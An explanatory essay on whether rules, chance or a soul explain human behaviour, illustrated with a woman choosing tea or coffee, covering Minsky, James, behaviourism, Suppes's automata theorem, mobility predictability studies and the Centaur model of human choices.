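# Rules, Chance or a Soul: Three Explanations of Human Behaviour and What Each Implies for Machine Minds

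## What are the three options, and where do they come from?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have given three main explanations of human behaviour. The first is that a person's circumstances, together with the laws of nature, fix everything the person does. The second is that the brain adds some random variation, so the laws fix only how likely each action is. The third is that a non-physical mind or soul steers the body. Which explanation is right bears on whether people have free will and whether a machine could ever match a human mind.

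Suppose a woman called Ruth chooses between tea and coffee each morning. In a hundred mornings, she drinks coffee seventy times and tea thirty times. She usually has coffee after a bad night, and if a friend asks why she had tea on Tuesday, she tends to say that she just felt like it.

### One choice, explained three ways

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave it its best-known form in 1814, when he described each state of the universe as the effect of the one before and the cause of the one after. If determinism is true, Ruth's tea on Tuesday followed from how she slept, what she drank on Monday, the smell of the kitchen and the condition of every cell in her brain. If that Tuesday were repeated exactly, she would drink tea again. These facts include her internal state,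 meaning whatever inside her (memory, thirst, habit) makes the same kitchen lead to tea on one day and coffee on another. In symbols, if *s* is her internal state and *x* is what reaches her senses, her drink is *f*(*s*, *x*), where the function *f* gives exactly one drink for each pair of values.

A stochastic process is one whose laws fix only the probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose Ruth's brain works like this, and her state on Tuesday gave her a 0.7 probability of choosing coffee. If the morning were replayed a thousand times, she would take coffee in about seven hundred replays and tea in the rest, and no further fact about the morning would explain the difference. Chance in this sense is easy to confuse with ignorance. A neighbour who knows nothing about Ruth's nights might also put the probability of coffee at seventy per cent, and would be right to even if determinism were true.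 A pseudo-random process follows a fixed rule but looks random to anyone who does not know the rule and its starting value. Ruth's record of seventy coffees and thirty teas is therefore compatible with both strict rules and real chance.

It is also compatible with a soul. An immaterial agent is a non-physical mind or soul that supposedly causes bodily actions. On this account, Ruth's brain gets her to the cupboard and lets her see both tins, but her soul, which is not part of her brain, moves her hand towards the tea. Even a scientist who knew every physical fact about that morning could not explain the movement from those facts alone.

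Rules and chance combine easily, because a rule can set the odds of an outcome that is then left to chance. Suppose a strict rule ties Ruth's odds to her sleep, so that she has coffee with probability 0.9 after a short night and 0.6 after a long one, and one night in three is short. Her overall rate of coffee is then (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.7, which matches the record. The same process can be described as drawing a random number *r* between 0 and 1 each morning and having coffee if *r* is smaller than the probability the rule gives for that morning. All the chance is then in *r*, and everything else is rule. Determinism is the limiting case in which every probability is either 0 or 1.

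An immaterial agent has no place on that scale. Saying that a soul moved Ruth's hand identifies what kind of thing caused the movement, but leaves open whether the soul itself follows rules. A soul with settled tastes, for example, might act very regularly.

### Minsky's account of why people believe in the will

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, presented rules, chance and the soul as alternative explanations of human behaviour and tried to explain why people are drawn to the soul. His paper *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965, reprinted 1968), which he had revised repeatedly since about 1954, begins with the idea of a model. A street map is a model of a city for a visitor to the extent that she can use it to answer her questions about the city. People carry a model of the world in their heads, which includes a model of themselves. Ruth, for example, can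 consult her self-model to say how tall she is. If someone asks her what kind of thing she is, she has to describe the self-model as a whole, and for that she needs a further, cruder model of it. Minsky calls the self-model M* and the model of it M**.

Minsky suggests that the self-model has two loosely joined parts, one dealing with the body as a mechanical object and the other with goals, meanings and social life. When Ruth says that she has a mind as well as a body, she is describing this division, and she gets confused when she tries to say more because the boundary between the parts is blurred. In another essay, *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, he gives a second reason why minds seem separable from bodies. People mostly want to know how a mind's states change, and one can describe those changes without mentioning what the mind's parts are made of. The same is true of a computer, so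 it is easy to imagine a mind in a machine for the same reason that it is easy to imagine one without a body.

The 1965 paper applies the same apparatus to free will. When Ruth asks herself how her mind works, she finds rules in some places, such as drinking coffee after a bad night, and none in others. She could attribute the gaps to chance, but chance leaves her no more in charge than the rules do. Minsky conjectures that people learn in childhood to recognise and resent compulsion, and later react the same way when told that laws govern what they do. So Ruth adds another region to her picture of herself, "a will or spirit or conscious agent". According to Minsky, this region is empty. Each time Ruth notices a regularity there, she moves it into the region of rules. He also remarks that people feel strongly that free will differs from "stochastic caprice" but cannot explain how.

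Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* repeats the argument in plainer words. In section 30.6, he states that everything in the universe, including brains, depends only on fixed laws and random accidents. In section 30.7, he calls these Cause and Chance and treats the will as a mythical third alternative. The box for the will is small in the accompanying drawing because people keep taking things out of it and hardly ever put anything in. Minsky observes that people once explained planets and storms by giving them spirits, and that this kind of explanation has been in decline for centuries. He does not advise anyone to give up the belief in free will, because praise, blame and the upbringing of children depend on it too heavily. He thinks people are more or less forced to keep the belief even though it is false.

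The word "agent" can mislead here, because the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, which is close to the opposite of a soul. It describes the "homunculus", a little person inside the person, as an unproductive and paradoxical idea. If a chooser inside Ruth explains why she had tea, someone still has to explain why the chooser preferred tea.

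Minsky's story may well be right about where the belief in a soul comes from, but explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. Psychologists can also explain why people believe in kitchen tables, which do exist. The story can still weaken one piece of evidence for a soul, the feeling of having a will beyond rules and chance. If Ruth would have that feeling whether or not she had such a will, the feeling gives her little reason to think that she has one.

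Minsky's sorting procedure would leave the box for the will empty whether or not people have souls, so the empty box doesn't tell us what people are made of. Suppose Ruth does have a soul, and it likes coffee on cold days. She would notice the pattern and file it under rules, and she would file anything without a pattern under chance. Minsky's 1986 conclusion that the will is a myth depends instead on the premise that laws and accidents are all there is. He presents that premise as the modern scientific view and does not argue for it, so its support has to come from physics and the study of the brain.

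Minsky expected that a machine clever enough to model itself would also have gaps in its self-model, and would be as confused and stubborn about mind and matter as people are. The strength of its convictions would be evidence only about its self-model. If he was right, a sincere-sounding report of free will, whether from a machine or from Ruth, does little to settle whether the speaker has it.

### The older argument that actions are either determined or random

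Information Philosopher's *Chance*, an entry on a website about the free-will debate, traces the history of Cause and Chance back to Leucippus, who held around 440 BCE that everything happens by reason and necessity and nothing by chance. Epicurus accepted the theory of atoms but wanted to avoid this result, so he proposed that atoms occasionally swerve from their paths. The obvious objection is that a swerve among Ruth's atoms happens to her and isn't something she does. Cicero's *On Fate* preserves a reply from the sceptic Carneades, who thought the Epicureans didn't need the swerve. He said that a voluntary movement of the mind is caused by its own nature, which is to be in our power. Philosophers have continued to look for an alternative to both necessity and chance.

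David Hume denied that there was a third option between chance and necessity. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he reduced necessity to the constant conjunction of two kinds of event and the mind's habit of passing from one to the other. Chance is the absence of these. Two kinds of event either always go together or they do not, so it is "impossible to admit of any medium betwixt chance and an absolute necessity". The argument is valid, but it depends on a very wide definition of chance. If Ruth chooses coffee after nine bad nights in ten, Hume would count her choice as chance as far as that pattern goes, even if an exact law fixes the rate at nine in ten.

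The modern version, which Information Philosopher calls the standard argument against free will, adds two claims about freedom to Hume's dichotomy. The first is that if earlier events determined Ruth's choice, it was not up to her. The second is that if the choice was random, it was not up to her either. Since every choice is either determined or random, none of her choices is up to her. Compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true, reject the first claim.

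In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, an 1884 address to Harvard divinity students, William James attacked the claim about random actions and coined the names for two kinds of determinist. Hard determinists talk openly of fate and the bondage of the will. Soft determinists hold the same view of causation but keep using the word "freedom", which James thought "a quagmire of evasion". He thought the real issue was the factual question of whether more than one future is ever possible. Determinists hold that the parts of the universe already in place permit only one continuation, while indeterminists hold that the parts have some "loose play" on one another.

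James illustrated this with his own walk home, which he could make by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He imagined taking Divinity Avenue, then having the powers governing the universe wipe out those ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall exactly as he was, and this time taking Oxford Street. A determinist has to say that one of these two walks was always impossible. But James argued that an onlooker who watched both couldn't tell which one, because each street fits his past and motives equally well.

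James concluded from this that "chance" is "a purely negative and relative term". Calling an event chance means only that nothing earlier guaranteed it, and the event might still be sensible or characteristic of the person. The standard argument therefore has a gap. Hume's dichotomy yields "random" only in the sense of "not fixed beforehand", but the claim that random choices are not up to anyone seems to need a stronger sense, such as "senseless" or "out of control". James showed that an undetermined choice need not be senseless, and he said that such acts look quite different to the person who performs them, but he did not explain how a person controls which way an undetermined choice goes.

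He also admitted that he could prove nothing. Facts about what happened, he said, cannot show whether something else might have happened instead. That seems right for a single walk home but is less convincing for a long series of choices, since a statistician can at least test whether strict rules or fixed odds fit the series better. Kyle Bromhall, writing in the journal *William James Studies*, thinks James was really arguing against logical determinism, not causal determinism. Logical determinism is roughly the doctrine that statements about the future are already true or false. If Bromhall is right, the address is less relevant to brains than its later readers have assumed.

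### Three questions that people run together

What produces Ruth's behaviour, whether she is free, and whether a machine could match her are separate questions. Two people can agree that strict rules produced her choice of tea and still disagree about whether she chose freely, because one is a compatibilist and the other a hard determinist. People who think a soul produced it can also disagree about machines, since a soul with regular habits might leave a record that a machine could copy.

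The questions are related. In a 1951 radio broadcast, Alan Turing worried that a machine imitating a brain would have to appear to have free will. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of logic shows that minds can do things no machine can, and he connected this with freedom. But each connection needs its own argument. Determinism alone does not show that a computer could do what Ruth does, because a law can fix an outcome that is impractical, or perhaps impossible, to compute.

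"Matching a human mind" also has at least three meanings, and an answer for one need not hold for the others.

- **Behaving as people do.** A machine matches Ruth in this sense if it picks drinks as she does. If chance plays a part in her choices, no machine could reproduce her exact sequence of teas and coffees except by luck, but neither could a second Ruth who started out the same down to the last atom. The fair test in that case is whether the machine has the same probabilities in the same circumstances.
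- **Working by the same kind of process.** A machine might look up the answer in a stored table of Ruth's past mornings. It could agree with her for weeks while having nothing in it that does the work of thirst, or of the memory of a bitter cup. If an immaterial agent makes Ruth's choices, a purely physical machine fails this test however well it copies her behaviour.
- **Having experiences.** Coffee tastes like something to Ruth. A machine could pass both of the other tests and leave it uncertain whether coffee, or anything else, is like something to the machine.

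### Who holds which view

Philosophers lean towards physical explanations and, by a larger margin, towards the view that people are free. The most detailed figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which invited 7,685 academic philosophers and received complete answers from 1,785, or 23 per cent. Almost all of those invited worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. PhilPeople's *Free will* results page shows 59.2 per cent accepting or leaning towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent towards libertarianism and 11.2 per cent towards no free will. Libertarianism here means that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. On the mind, 51.9 per cent favoured physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical, and 32.1 per cent favoured non-physicalism.

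None of these answers corresponds exactly to rules, chance or a soul. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true. Some libertarians require only chance in the right place in the brain. Others believe in agent causation, in which the person as such causes the action, with or without a soul. Non-physicalism is much broader than belief in an immaterial agent, because many non-physicalists think experience is something over and above the physical but do not think it causes bodily movement. On a narrower question about consciousness, which fewer respondents answered, 22.0 per cent favoured dualism, probably including some who doubt that a soul moves the body.

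The survey also asked about machine consciousness, which is the sense of "match" that concerns experience. Asked which groups include some conscious members, 39.2 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards future AI systems, and 26.8 per cent rejected them. Only 3.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards the AI systems of 2020, which were far weaker than today's.

Most Americans believe in the soul. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 2023–24, 86 per cent of US adults said that humans have a soul or spirit in addition to their physical bodies (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025, *Religious and spiritual beliefs*). The share was 95 per cent among Christians, 90 per cent among Buddhists, 88 per cent among Muslims, 67 per cent among agnostics and a third among atheists. An earlier survey by the Pew Research Center (2023) put the national figure at 83 per cent. There is no strong reason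 to expect a large change since then, because *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) found no clear evidence that any generation had become more religious in recent years.

Comparable figures for other countries are harder to find. The closest are for belief in life after death, which a median of 64 per cent of adults across 36 countries hold, according to Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries* (2025), a report on another Pew study. Neither the afterlife question nor the American question about souls covers what a soul does in everyday life. Someone can believe that her soul will outlive her body and also that her brain alone makes her choose coffee.

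## Can the stimulus alone fix what a person does?

In the simplest deterministic account of behaviour, what a person does depends only on what is reaching her senses at the time, and not on her internal state, so response = *f*(stimulus). For Ruth's drinks, *f*(*s*, *x*) becomes *f*(*x*). Few people have held exactly this view, but something close to it guided research on behaviour for decades.

### From reflexes to behaviourism

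René Descartes supplied the model in his *Treatise on Man*, written in the early 1630s. He proposed that when a fire burns a man's foot, the heat tugs a fine thread inside the nerve. The thread opens a pore in the brain, and a fluid called animal spirits runs down to the muscles that pull the foot away. Descartes thought that animals were only machines of this kind, but that people also had a soul, which he needed to explain speech and reasoning.

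T. H. Huxley dropped the exception for people in an 1874 lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. In one of his examples, a frog whose spinal cord is severed from its brain wipes acid off its skin with the nearer foot, and if someone holds that foot down, it eventually uses the other. Huxley took this as evidence that purposeful-looking movement does not need consciousness. He concluded that people are conscious automata, and that consciousness accompanies the brain's work as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive, without affecting it. But his argument would hold equally well if behaviour depended on the condition of the brain as well as the present stimulus.

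John B. Watson turned the idea into a research programme in his 1913 paper *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*. Behaviourists would give up introspection and try to predict and control behaviour. He wrote that in a finished psychology, one could predict the response from the stimulus and infer the stimulus from the response. Watson knew that heredity and habit shape what people do, so his *f* could differ between people and change with training. But without further learning, the same stimulus should produce the same response in the same person.

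B. F. Skinner moved a good way from this formula. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses more often afterwards, although nothing in the box sets off the press the way fire sets off the withdrawal of a foot. Skinner therefore looked for the causes of such behaviour mainly in its past consequences. He also spoke of the probability of a response rather than, as Watson had, of the response itself. But he said in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that a science of behaviour has to assume that behaviour is determined, so he was not suggesting that brains contain real chance.

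In the same book, Skinner thought that if going without water makes people thirsty, and thirst makes them drink, a scientist could explain the drinking by the lack of water and leave out the thirst. He accepted that inner states exist but thought they added nothing to the explanation. He used the organism's history to explain what other psychologists explained by its inner state, so he did not think that the present stimulus alone fixes behaviour either.

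### Three cups of coffee

Suppose a colleague offers Ruth coffee four times in one day, in the same words and the same kitchen. She says yes three times and then no. A function gives one output for each input, so no function of the offer alone can produce both answers.

A defender of the strict account could reply that the stimuli were different. By the fourth offer, Ruth's heart is beating faster and there are three dirty cups in the sink. But signals from her own body reflect her internal state, so an account that counts them as stimuli still depends on that state. Some relevant facts also produce no signal. If Ruth promised her doctor last week to stop at three cups, nothing in the kitchen reminds her of the promise, so she has to remember it herself.

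We can fix this by letting the response depend on the state as well as the stimulus, and by saying how the state changes. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that does this with a limited number of states. Its present state and input determine its next state and its output. The idea was linked to living things early on. The logician Stephen Kleene's research memorandum of August 1951, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, opens with "an organism or robot" that receives stimuli and performs actions. A finite automaton for Ruth needs four states, one for each number of cups since she woke up, and two inputs.

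| Present state | Input: an offer of coffee | Input: a night's sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cups | says yes; next state 1 cup | no answer; next state 0 cups |
| 1 cup | says yes; next state 2 cups | no answer; next state 0 cups |
| 2 cups | says yes; next state 3 cups | no answer; next state 0 cups |
| 3 cups | says no; next state 3 cups | no answer; next state 0 cups |

Four offers in a row, starting from 0 cups, produce the answers yes, yes, yes, no. Everything in the table follows strict rules, so the failure of *f*(stimulus) does not refute determinism.

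A state is in effect a summary of the past that keeps only what matters for the future. In this table, Ruth is in the same state whether she drank her three cups by ten in the morning or spread them over the whole day, because no later series of offers would get different answers from her. Skinner could therefore use histories instead of states, provided he knew enough of them. Someone who arrives at noon and hears Ruth say yes once knows neither her history nor her state, and so can't tell what she will say to the next offer. Nelson (1975) makes the general point in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* that an observer can fully describe the rules of some automata and still be unable to predict their behaviour without their complete history or indirect evidence of their present state.

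### What Lashley and Chomsky refuted

Some behaviourists tried to explain long sequences of behaviour without appealing to internal plans. In their chaining theory, each movement causes sensations that are the stimulus for the next movement. A pianist's third note would then be a response to the feel of playing the second.

The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley, in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), argued against the theory that the sensation from each movement sets off the next. A musician's fingers can make up to sixteen strokes a second, which he thought left too little time for a sensation to travel to the brain and set off the next stroke. He also pointed out that the same elements occur in many orders. The sounds of the word "right", reversed, give roughly "tire", so no fixed link from one sound to the next can account for both words. Slips of the tongue are further evidence,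 because someone who says "our queer old dean" when she means "our dear old queen" has produced the start of "queen" two words early, and so must already have been preparing that word.

Lashley's argument counts strongly against chains that run out through the muscles and back through the senses. It is compatible with determinism, because a plan that is active in the brain before the first word is an internal state, and strict rules could govern what it does. It also does not apply to every form of chaining. *Why Private Events Are Associative* (Epstein, 2009) defends a version in which every response, including a private one that nobody else can observe, also acts as a stimulus and changes the probability of later responses. A private response in the brain can do this without sensory feedback from the fingers. But a private response that carries information from one moment to the next functions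 as an internal state, so this version gives up the strict account even though it keeps the word "stimulus".

In his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Noam Chomsky argued that the terms Skinner had tried to extend from animal experiments to speech lost their meaning outside the laboratory. On Skinner's account, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky replied that the viewer might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or might have asked about last summer's camping trip. If psychologists identify the controlling stimulus only after hearing the remark, they can't use it to predict the remark. Chomsky objected similarly to "reinforcement", which Skinner stretched to cover rewards that the speaker only imagines or hopes for. He also doubted that careful reinforcement by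 parents could explain how quickly children acquire a grammar.

Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970), arguing that much of the review criticised doctrines Skinner did not hold, and that Skinner's hypothesis that speech obeys the same laws as other behaviour was reasonable. On this reading, the painting influences what a person says, but so do the listener, the speaker's needs and recent events. Skinner would therefore expect different remarks on different occasions.

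This is a fair answer to the charge that Skinner tied each stimulus to one remark, but a weaker one to the complaint about prediction, because a psychologist who can always find another influence afterwards has not predicted what the viewer will say. Chomsky's review therefore weakens the claim that Skinner had explained speech, and any hope of predicting remarks from the scene in front of the speaker. It does not count against determinism, because the grammar that Chomsky thought speakers carry in their heads is itself a system of rules.

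### Can learned links build a machine with states?

The review led many linguists to the stronger conclusion that no theory built from stimuli, responses and conditioning could explain any central part of language learning, even in principle. The philosopher Patrick Suppes set out to refute this. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969), he showed that an idealised learner could acquire the structure of a finite automaton through conditioning alone.

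In one example, a rat in a maze sees a black or a white card at each junction and turns left or right. A black card means it should repeat its last turn, and a white card means it should switch. A rat that only links each card to a turn will never master the task, because the correct turn for each card depends on the rat's last turn. Suppes's solution was to count the pair (last turn, present card) as the stimulus. There are four such pairs, each with one correct response, and the last turn serves as an internal state. Suppes's colleagues could not agree on whether a rat would learn this, but Phoebe Diebold and Ebbe Ebbesen trained two pigeons to behave like a two-state automaton, using an external signal to remind the birds of their last response. The error rate was well under 1 per cent over runs of several hundred responses.

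The theorem of Suppes is that, whichever connected finite automaton one picks, conditioning can turn some idealised learner into a match for it. "Connected" means that some series of inputs leads to each state. The learner and the automaton match state for state, but the theorem promises this only in the limit of unlimited training. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The learner treats each pair of last response and present stimulus as a single pattern.
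- Every stimulus has some chance of appearing on every trial, whatever has happened before.
- A learner that has not yet learned a pattern guesses, and every response has some chance of being the guess.
- The trainer always reinforces the response that the automaton's table requires, and each time there is a fixed chance *c*, greater than zero, that an unlearned pattern becomes linked to that response.

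The trainer never reinforces a wrong response, so the learner keeps each correct link it forms. The other assumptions imply that, once training is under way, the chance of learning a new pattern on any given trial is at least some fixed positive number while any pattern remains unlearned. The learner therefore eventually forms all the links with probability 1, and from then on it follows the automaton's table.

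Suppes did not claim that children learn to speak this way. The result applies only to regular languages, the simple kind that a finite automaton can recognise, and he was answering a claim about what is possible in principle. He also used it to show how little of conditioning theory the textbook experiments had covered. In an experiment where an animal learns to tell black from white, the correct response depends only on the card, not on the state, so the experiment fits the strict account, which is a special case of the automaton.

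### The replies to Suppes

Ruth's coffee habit shows a gap in the theorem. Suppes identified each internal state with a response, so a learner with four states needs four different responses. But Ruth says yes in three different states, so her last "yes" doesn't show whether she has had one cup, two or three. The same pair ("yes", offer) should sometimes lead to another yes and sometimes to a no. The rat had the same difficulty with the white card. Ruth could avoid this problem by saying "first", "second" and "third" instead, or by counting silently, though a silent count is an internal state.

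The philosopher R. J. Nelson raised the general form of this objection. In 1969 he argued that nobody can describe the behaviour of some automata without referring to internal states, so behaviourism is false if animals resemble such automata. This seemed to contradict Suppes. As a review of Nelson's 1975 article explains, Nelson removed the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of machine. Suppes's theorem is about acceptors, which start in a fixed state and accept or reject each string of inputs. Ruth's table describes a transducer, which has a separate rule for its outputs and can start in any state.

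Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, accepted Nelson's point but said that the theorem's main limitation was its reliance on a trainer who always indicates the correct response. He described a new theorem in which the learner makes a series of unobserved internal responses and is told only whether its final answer was right. A right answer can strengthen the links it has just used, and a wrong one can undo them. The learner still comes to classify things as the automaton does, but need not share its internal structure. Suppes remarked that whether to call the unobserved steps "responses" or "internal states" was a matter of terminology. That concedes most of what Nelson wanted, since the theory is no longer limited to observable inputs and outputs.

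Michael Arbib, who worked on the theory of automata, doubted that anyone could learn enough links in the time available. In his example, a plan with eight components of four states each has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible states, and a learner would need a link for each state paired with each input. He also worried that the senses would be overloaded if they had to carry a full report on the learner's own progress as well as information about the world. Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, replied that Arbib had not proved that any mental task needs so many states. Adding two numbers in columns takes only two, "carry" and "no carry". To add 47 and 15, the machine adds 7 and 5, writes 2, moves to the "carry" state, and then adds 4, 1 and the carried 1 to get 6. A learner also need not enter every possible state, just as a person can toss a coin a hundred times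 without going through all 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

In a later postscript, Arbib made fun of Suppes's proof for avoiding a few internal states by introducing a vast number of states of conditioning. For a four-state, two-input machine like Ruth's, Suppes's formula gives 4 × 2⁹ = 2,048 states of conditioning. The joke is a little unfair, because these are the possible stages of learning, and the learner has to acquire only nine links, including one that starts the machine. But Arbib was right to worry about time, since a proof that learning eventually finishes doesn't rule out its taking a million years. Suppes wrote in 1975 that a satisfactory theory would have to predict roughly when human learners stop making mistakes.

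### Could a finite automaton do everything a person does?

In 1957 F. H. George claimed in the journal *Philosophy* that finite automata could in principle show all human behaviour. *Finite Automata* (George, 1958) used the term as the newer name for learning machines, so he had in mind machines that could acquire new behaviour. Such a machine's state includes what it has learned.

If a brain has *n* parts, each of which can be in one of two conditions, it has 2ⁿ possible states. That number is enormous but finite, so if strict laws fix each next state and output, the brain is a finite automaton. This argument assumes that differences in quantities such as voltage don't matter below some level of detail. It also assumes that neither chance nor a soul interferes, so it can't be used to show that they don't.

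Chomsky had argued that English allows clauses inside clauses without limit, and no finite automaton can keep track of unlimited nesting. Language is not a counterexample, though, because people can't keep track of it either. Most listeners get lost after two or three levels, as one would expect of a system with limited memory.

In their printed reply in *Thinking And Machines*, Ritchie and Mays (1957) challenged George to say whether any machine had ever produced an "incalculable" response. To qualify, a response had to be absent from the results after someone had calculated them from the machine's design and inputs. It was not enough that nobody had bothered to work the response out. The response also had to be a specific answer to something in the situation, not the product of chance or a breakdown.

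No working finite automaton could pass this test, because its table and present state fix what it does. Machines that surprise their designers don't pass either. A language model's builders often fail to foresee its answers, but they can calculate them from its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses. The test separates people from machines only if people can pass it. Someone would need a full specification of Ruth to show that her fourth answer could not be calculated.

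## How much of what people do can be predicted?

Even if strict rules govern Ruth's behaviour, an observer who can't see her internal state will sometimes guess wrong. Researchers have measured how often such guesses succeed when based only on people's past actions, circumstances and answers to questions.

### Measuring unpredictability

Suppose Tom has tea on 80 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, and nothing a forecaster could find out, such as the weather or what he drank yesterday, changes those odds. A forecaster who predicts tea every morning will be right 80 per cent of the time, and no forecaster can do better in the long run. One who tries to copy Tom's habits by predicting coffee on a random fifth of mornings will be right only (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68 per cent of the time.

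Entropy measures this kind of unpredictability. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so tea carries 0.32 bits and coffee, which is rarer, carries 2.32. Entropy is the average surprise:

*H* = (0.8 × 0.32) + (0.2 × 2.32) = 0.72 bits per choice.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

This limit holds only if there is no further pattern. Someone who repeats a cycle of tea on four mornings and coffee on the fifth also has tea on 80 per cent of mornings, but a forecaster who spots the cycle will never be wrong. The entropy that limits a forecaster is therefore what remains after she has used everything she knows.

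Lower entropy does not always mean more correct forecasts. In the example where Ruth has coffee with probability 0.9 after a short night and 0.6 after a long one, her choices have an entropy of 0.88 bits for someone who doesn't know how she slept and 0.80 bits for someone who does. But coffee is the better guess in both cases, so both forecasters are right 70 per cent of the time. The one who knows how she slept has a better idea of when to be confident.

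### Where people go

Phone companies hold long records of where their customers have been, so movement is a convenient test of how predictable people are. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of billing records for 50,000 frequent phone users. Each call revealed the nearest phone tower, which placed the caller within an area of about three square kilometres. The typical person's location was unknown for about 70 per cent of hours, so the researchers had to extrapolate to estimate the entropy of a complete record. They dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps.

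If the typical person had moved at random among the places he visited, the entropy of his location would have been about 6 bits per hour, equivalent to 2⁶ = 64 equally likely places. Taking the order and timing of his visits into account lowers this to about 0.8 bits, equivalent to 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 places.

They converted entropy into a maximum hit rate with a result called Fano's inequality. Suppose a forecaster chooses among *N* places and is right with probability *Π*. Someone who has heard the forecast and wants to know where the person really was needs two pieces of information. One is whether the forecast was right, which takes *H*(*Π*) bits on average, where *H*(*Π*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *Π* and 1 − *Π*. If the forecast was wrong, she also needs to know which of the other *N* − 1 places is correct, which takes at most log₂(*N* − 1) bits. The remaining entropy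 *S* can't be greater than the total:

*S* ≤ *H*(*Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1).

For any forecaster who does better than random guessing, the right-hand side gets smaller as *Π* rises, so the highest possible hit rate is the one that makes the two sides equal. With 64 places and a hit rate of 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.42 = 0.79 bits, close to the typical person's 0.8. Tom has only two options, so the last term is zero, and his 0.72 bits give a maximum of 80 per cent, as before.

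Song and colleagues found that the maximum possible accuracy in predicting a person's location was close to 93 per cent for most people and at least 80 per cent for everyone. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed within ten. The researchers did not make forecasts that were 93 per cent accurate, however. The simple rule of guessing the place where a person is usually found at that hour of the week was right about 70 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent at night.

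The 93 per cent limit may be too low. The researchers estimated entropy with a method from data compression, and *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) explains that this method tends to overestimate entropy, and so underestimate predictability, when records are short or a person visits many places. But the figure also makes people's decisions to go somewhere seem more predictable than they are. *From A to B* (2016), which used satellite positioning data from 604 people, notes that limits above 90 per cent come from studies that forecast where a person will be in the next interval of time. If Ruth sits at her desk from nine to five, a forecaster who says each hour that she will stay there will easily be right seven times. New places are much harder to predict, because a forecaster who has only Ruth's past movements can't name a café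 she has never been to. In a study of more than 400 people, *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* found that first visits, and places people went to only once, were a major limit on accuracy.

### Can people be unpredictable on purpose?

In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built machines that played a guessing game against people who were trying to be unpredictable. D. W. Hagelbarger built the first and described it in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) as a step towards computers that could adjust to a changing environment. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler one and described it in a 1953 memo. According to Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the player moved a lever left or right after the machine had secretly predicted the move. The machine scored a point if its prediction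 was right, and otherwise the player did.

Shannon's machine had only eight states, according to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*. Each recorded whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed sides between them. If the player had done the same thing the last two times he was in a given situation, such as changing sides after two losses, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

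A player who really chose at random would win half the rounds against any machine, but people find this extremely hard to do, as Satat notes in *Mind Reader*, a project report on a modern version. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* describes a contest between software versions of both machines. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's, and a simple newer program beat both. Another recent program, which keeps revising its model of its opponent, beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

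A program needs only a small advantage to win most long games. If it predicts 55 per cent of a player's moves, it will win about nine in ten 200-round games. The player's choices could still have an entropy of 0.99 bits each, barely less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. These games show that people have habits they can't easily suppress, but those habits may be weak.

A player can also defeat the machine by following a strict rule. Suppose Ruth has memorised a few hundred digits of π and moves the lever left for odd digits and right for even ones. Her moves are pseudo-random, so Shannon's machine would do no better than chance against her.

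### One model for many experiments

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, for any experiment that they could write out in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on the records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments included gambling on slot machines, remembering letters and predicting the weather from cards. Each record gave the instructions in text, followed by everything one participant did, and they trained the model to predict only the participant's responses.

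The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants from each experiment, whom they had held back from training. They scored each model by the average surprise of the real responses, given the probabilities the model had assigned them. Converted to bits, the score was about 0.63 for Centaur, 0.84 for Llama without the extra training and 0.81 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur gave people's actual responses a probability of roughly 64 per cent, while the others gave them 56 or 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Average surprise can't stay below the true entropy in the long run, so some of the 0.63 bits may be real unpredictability and the rest is Centaur's error.

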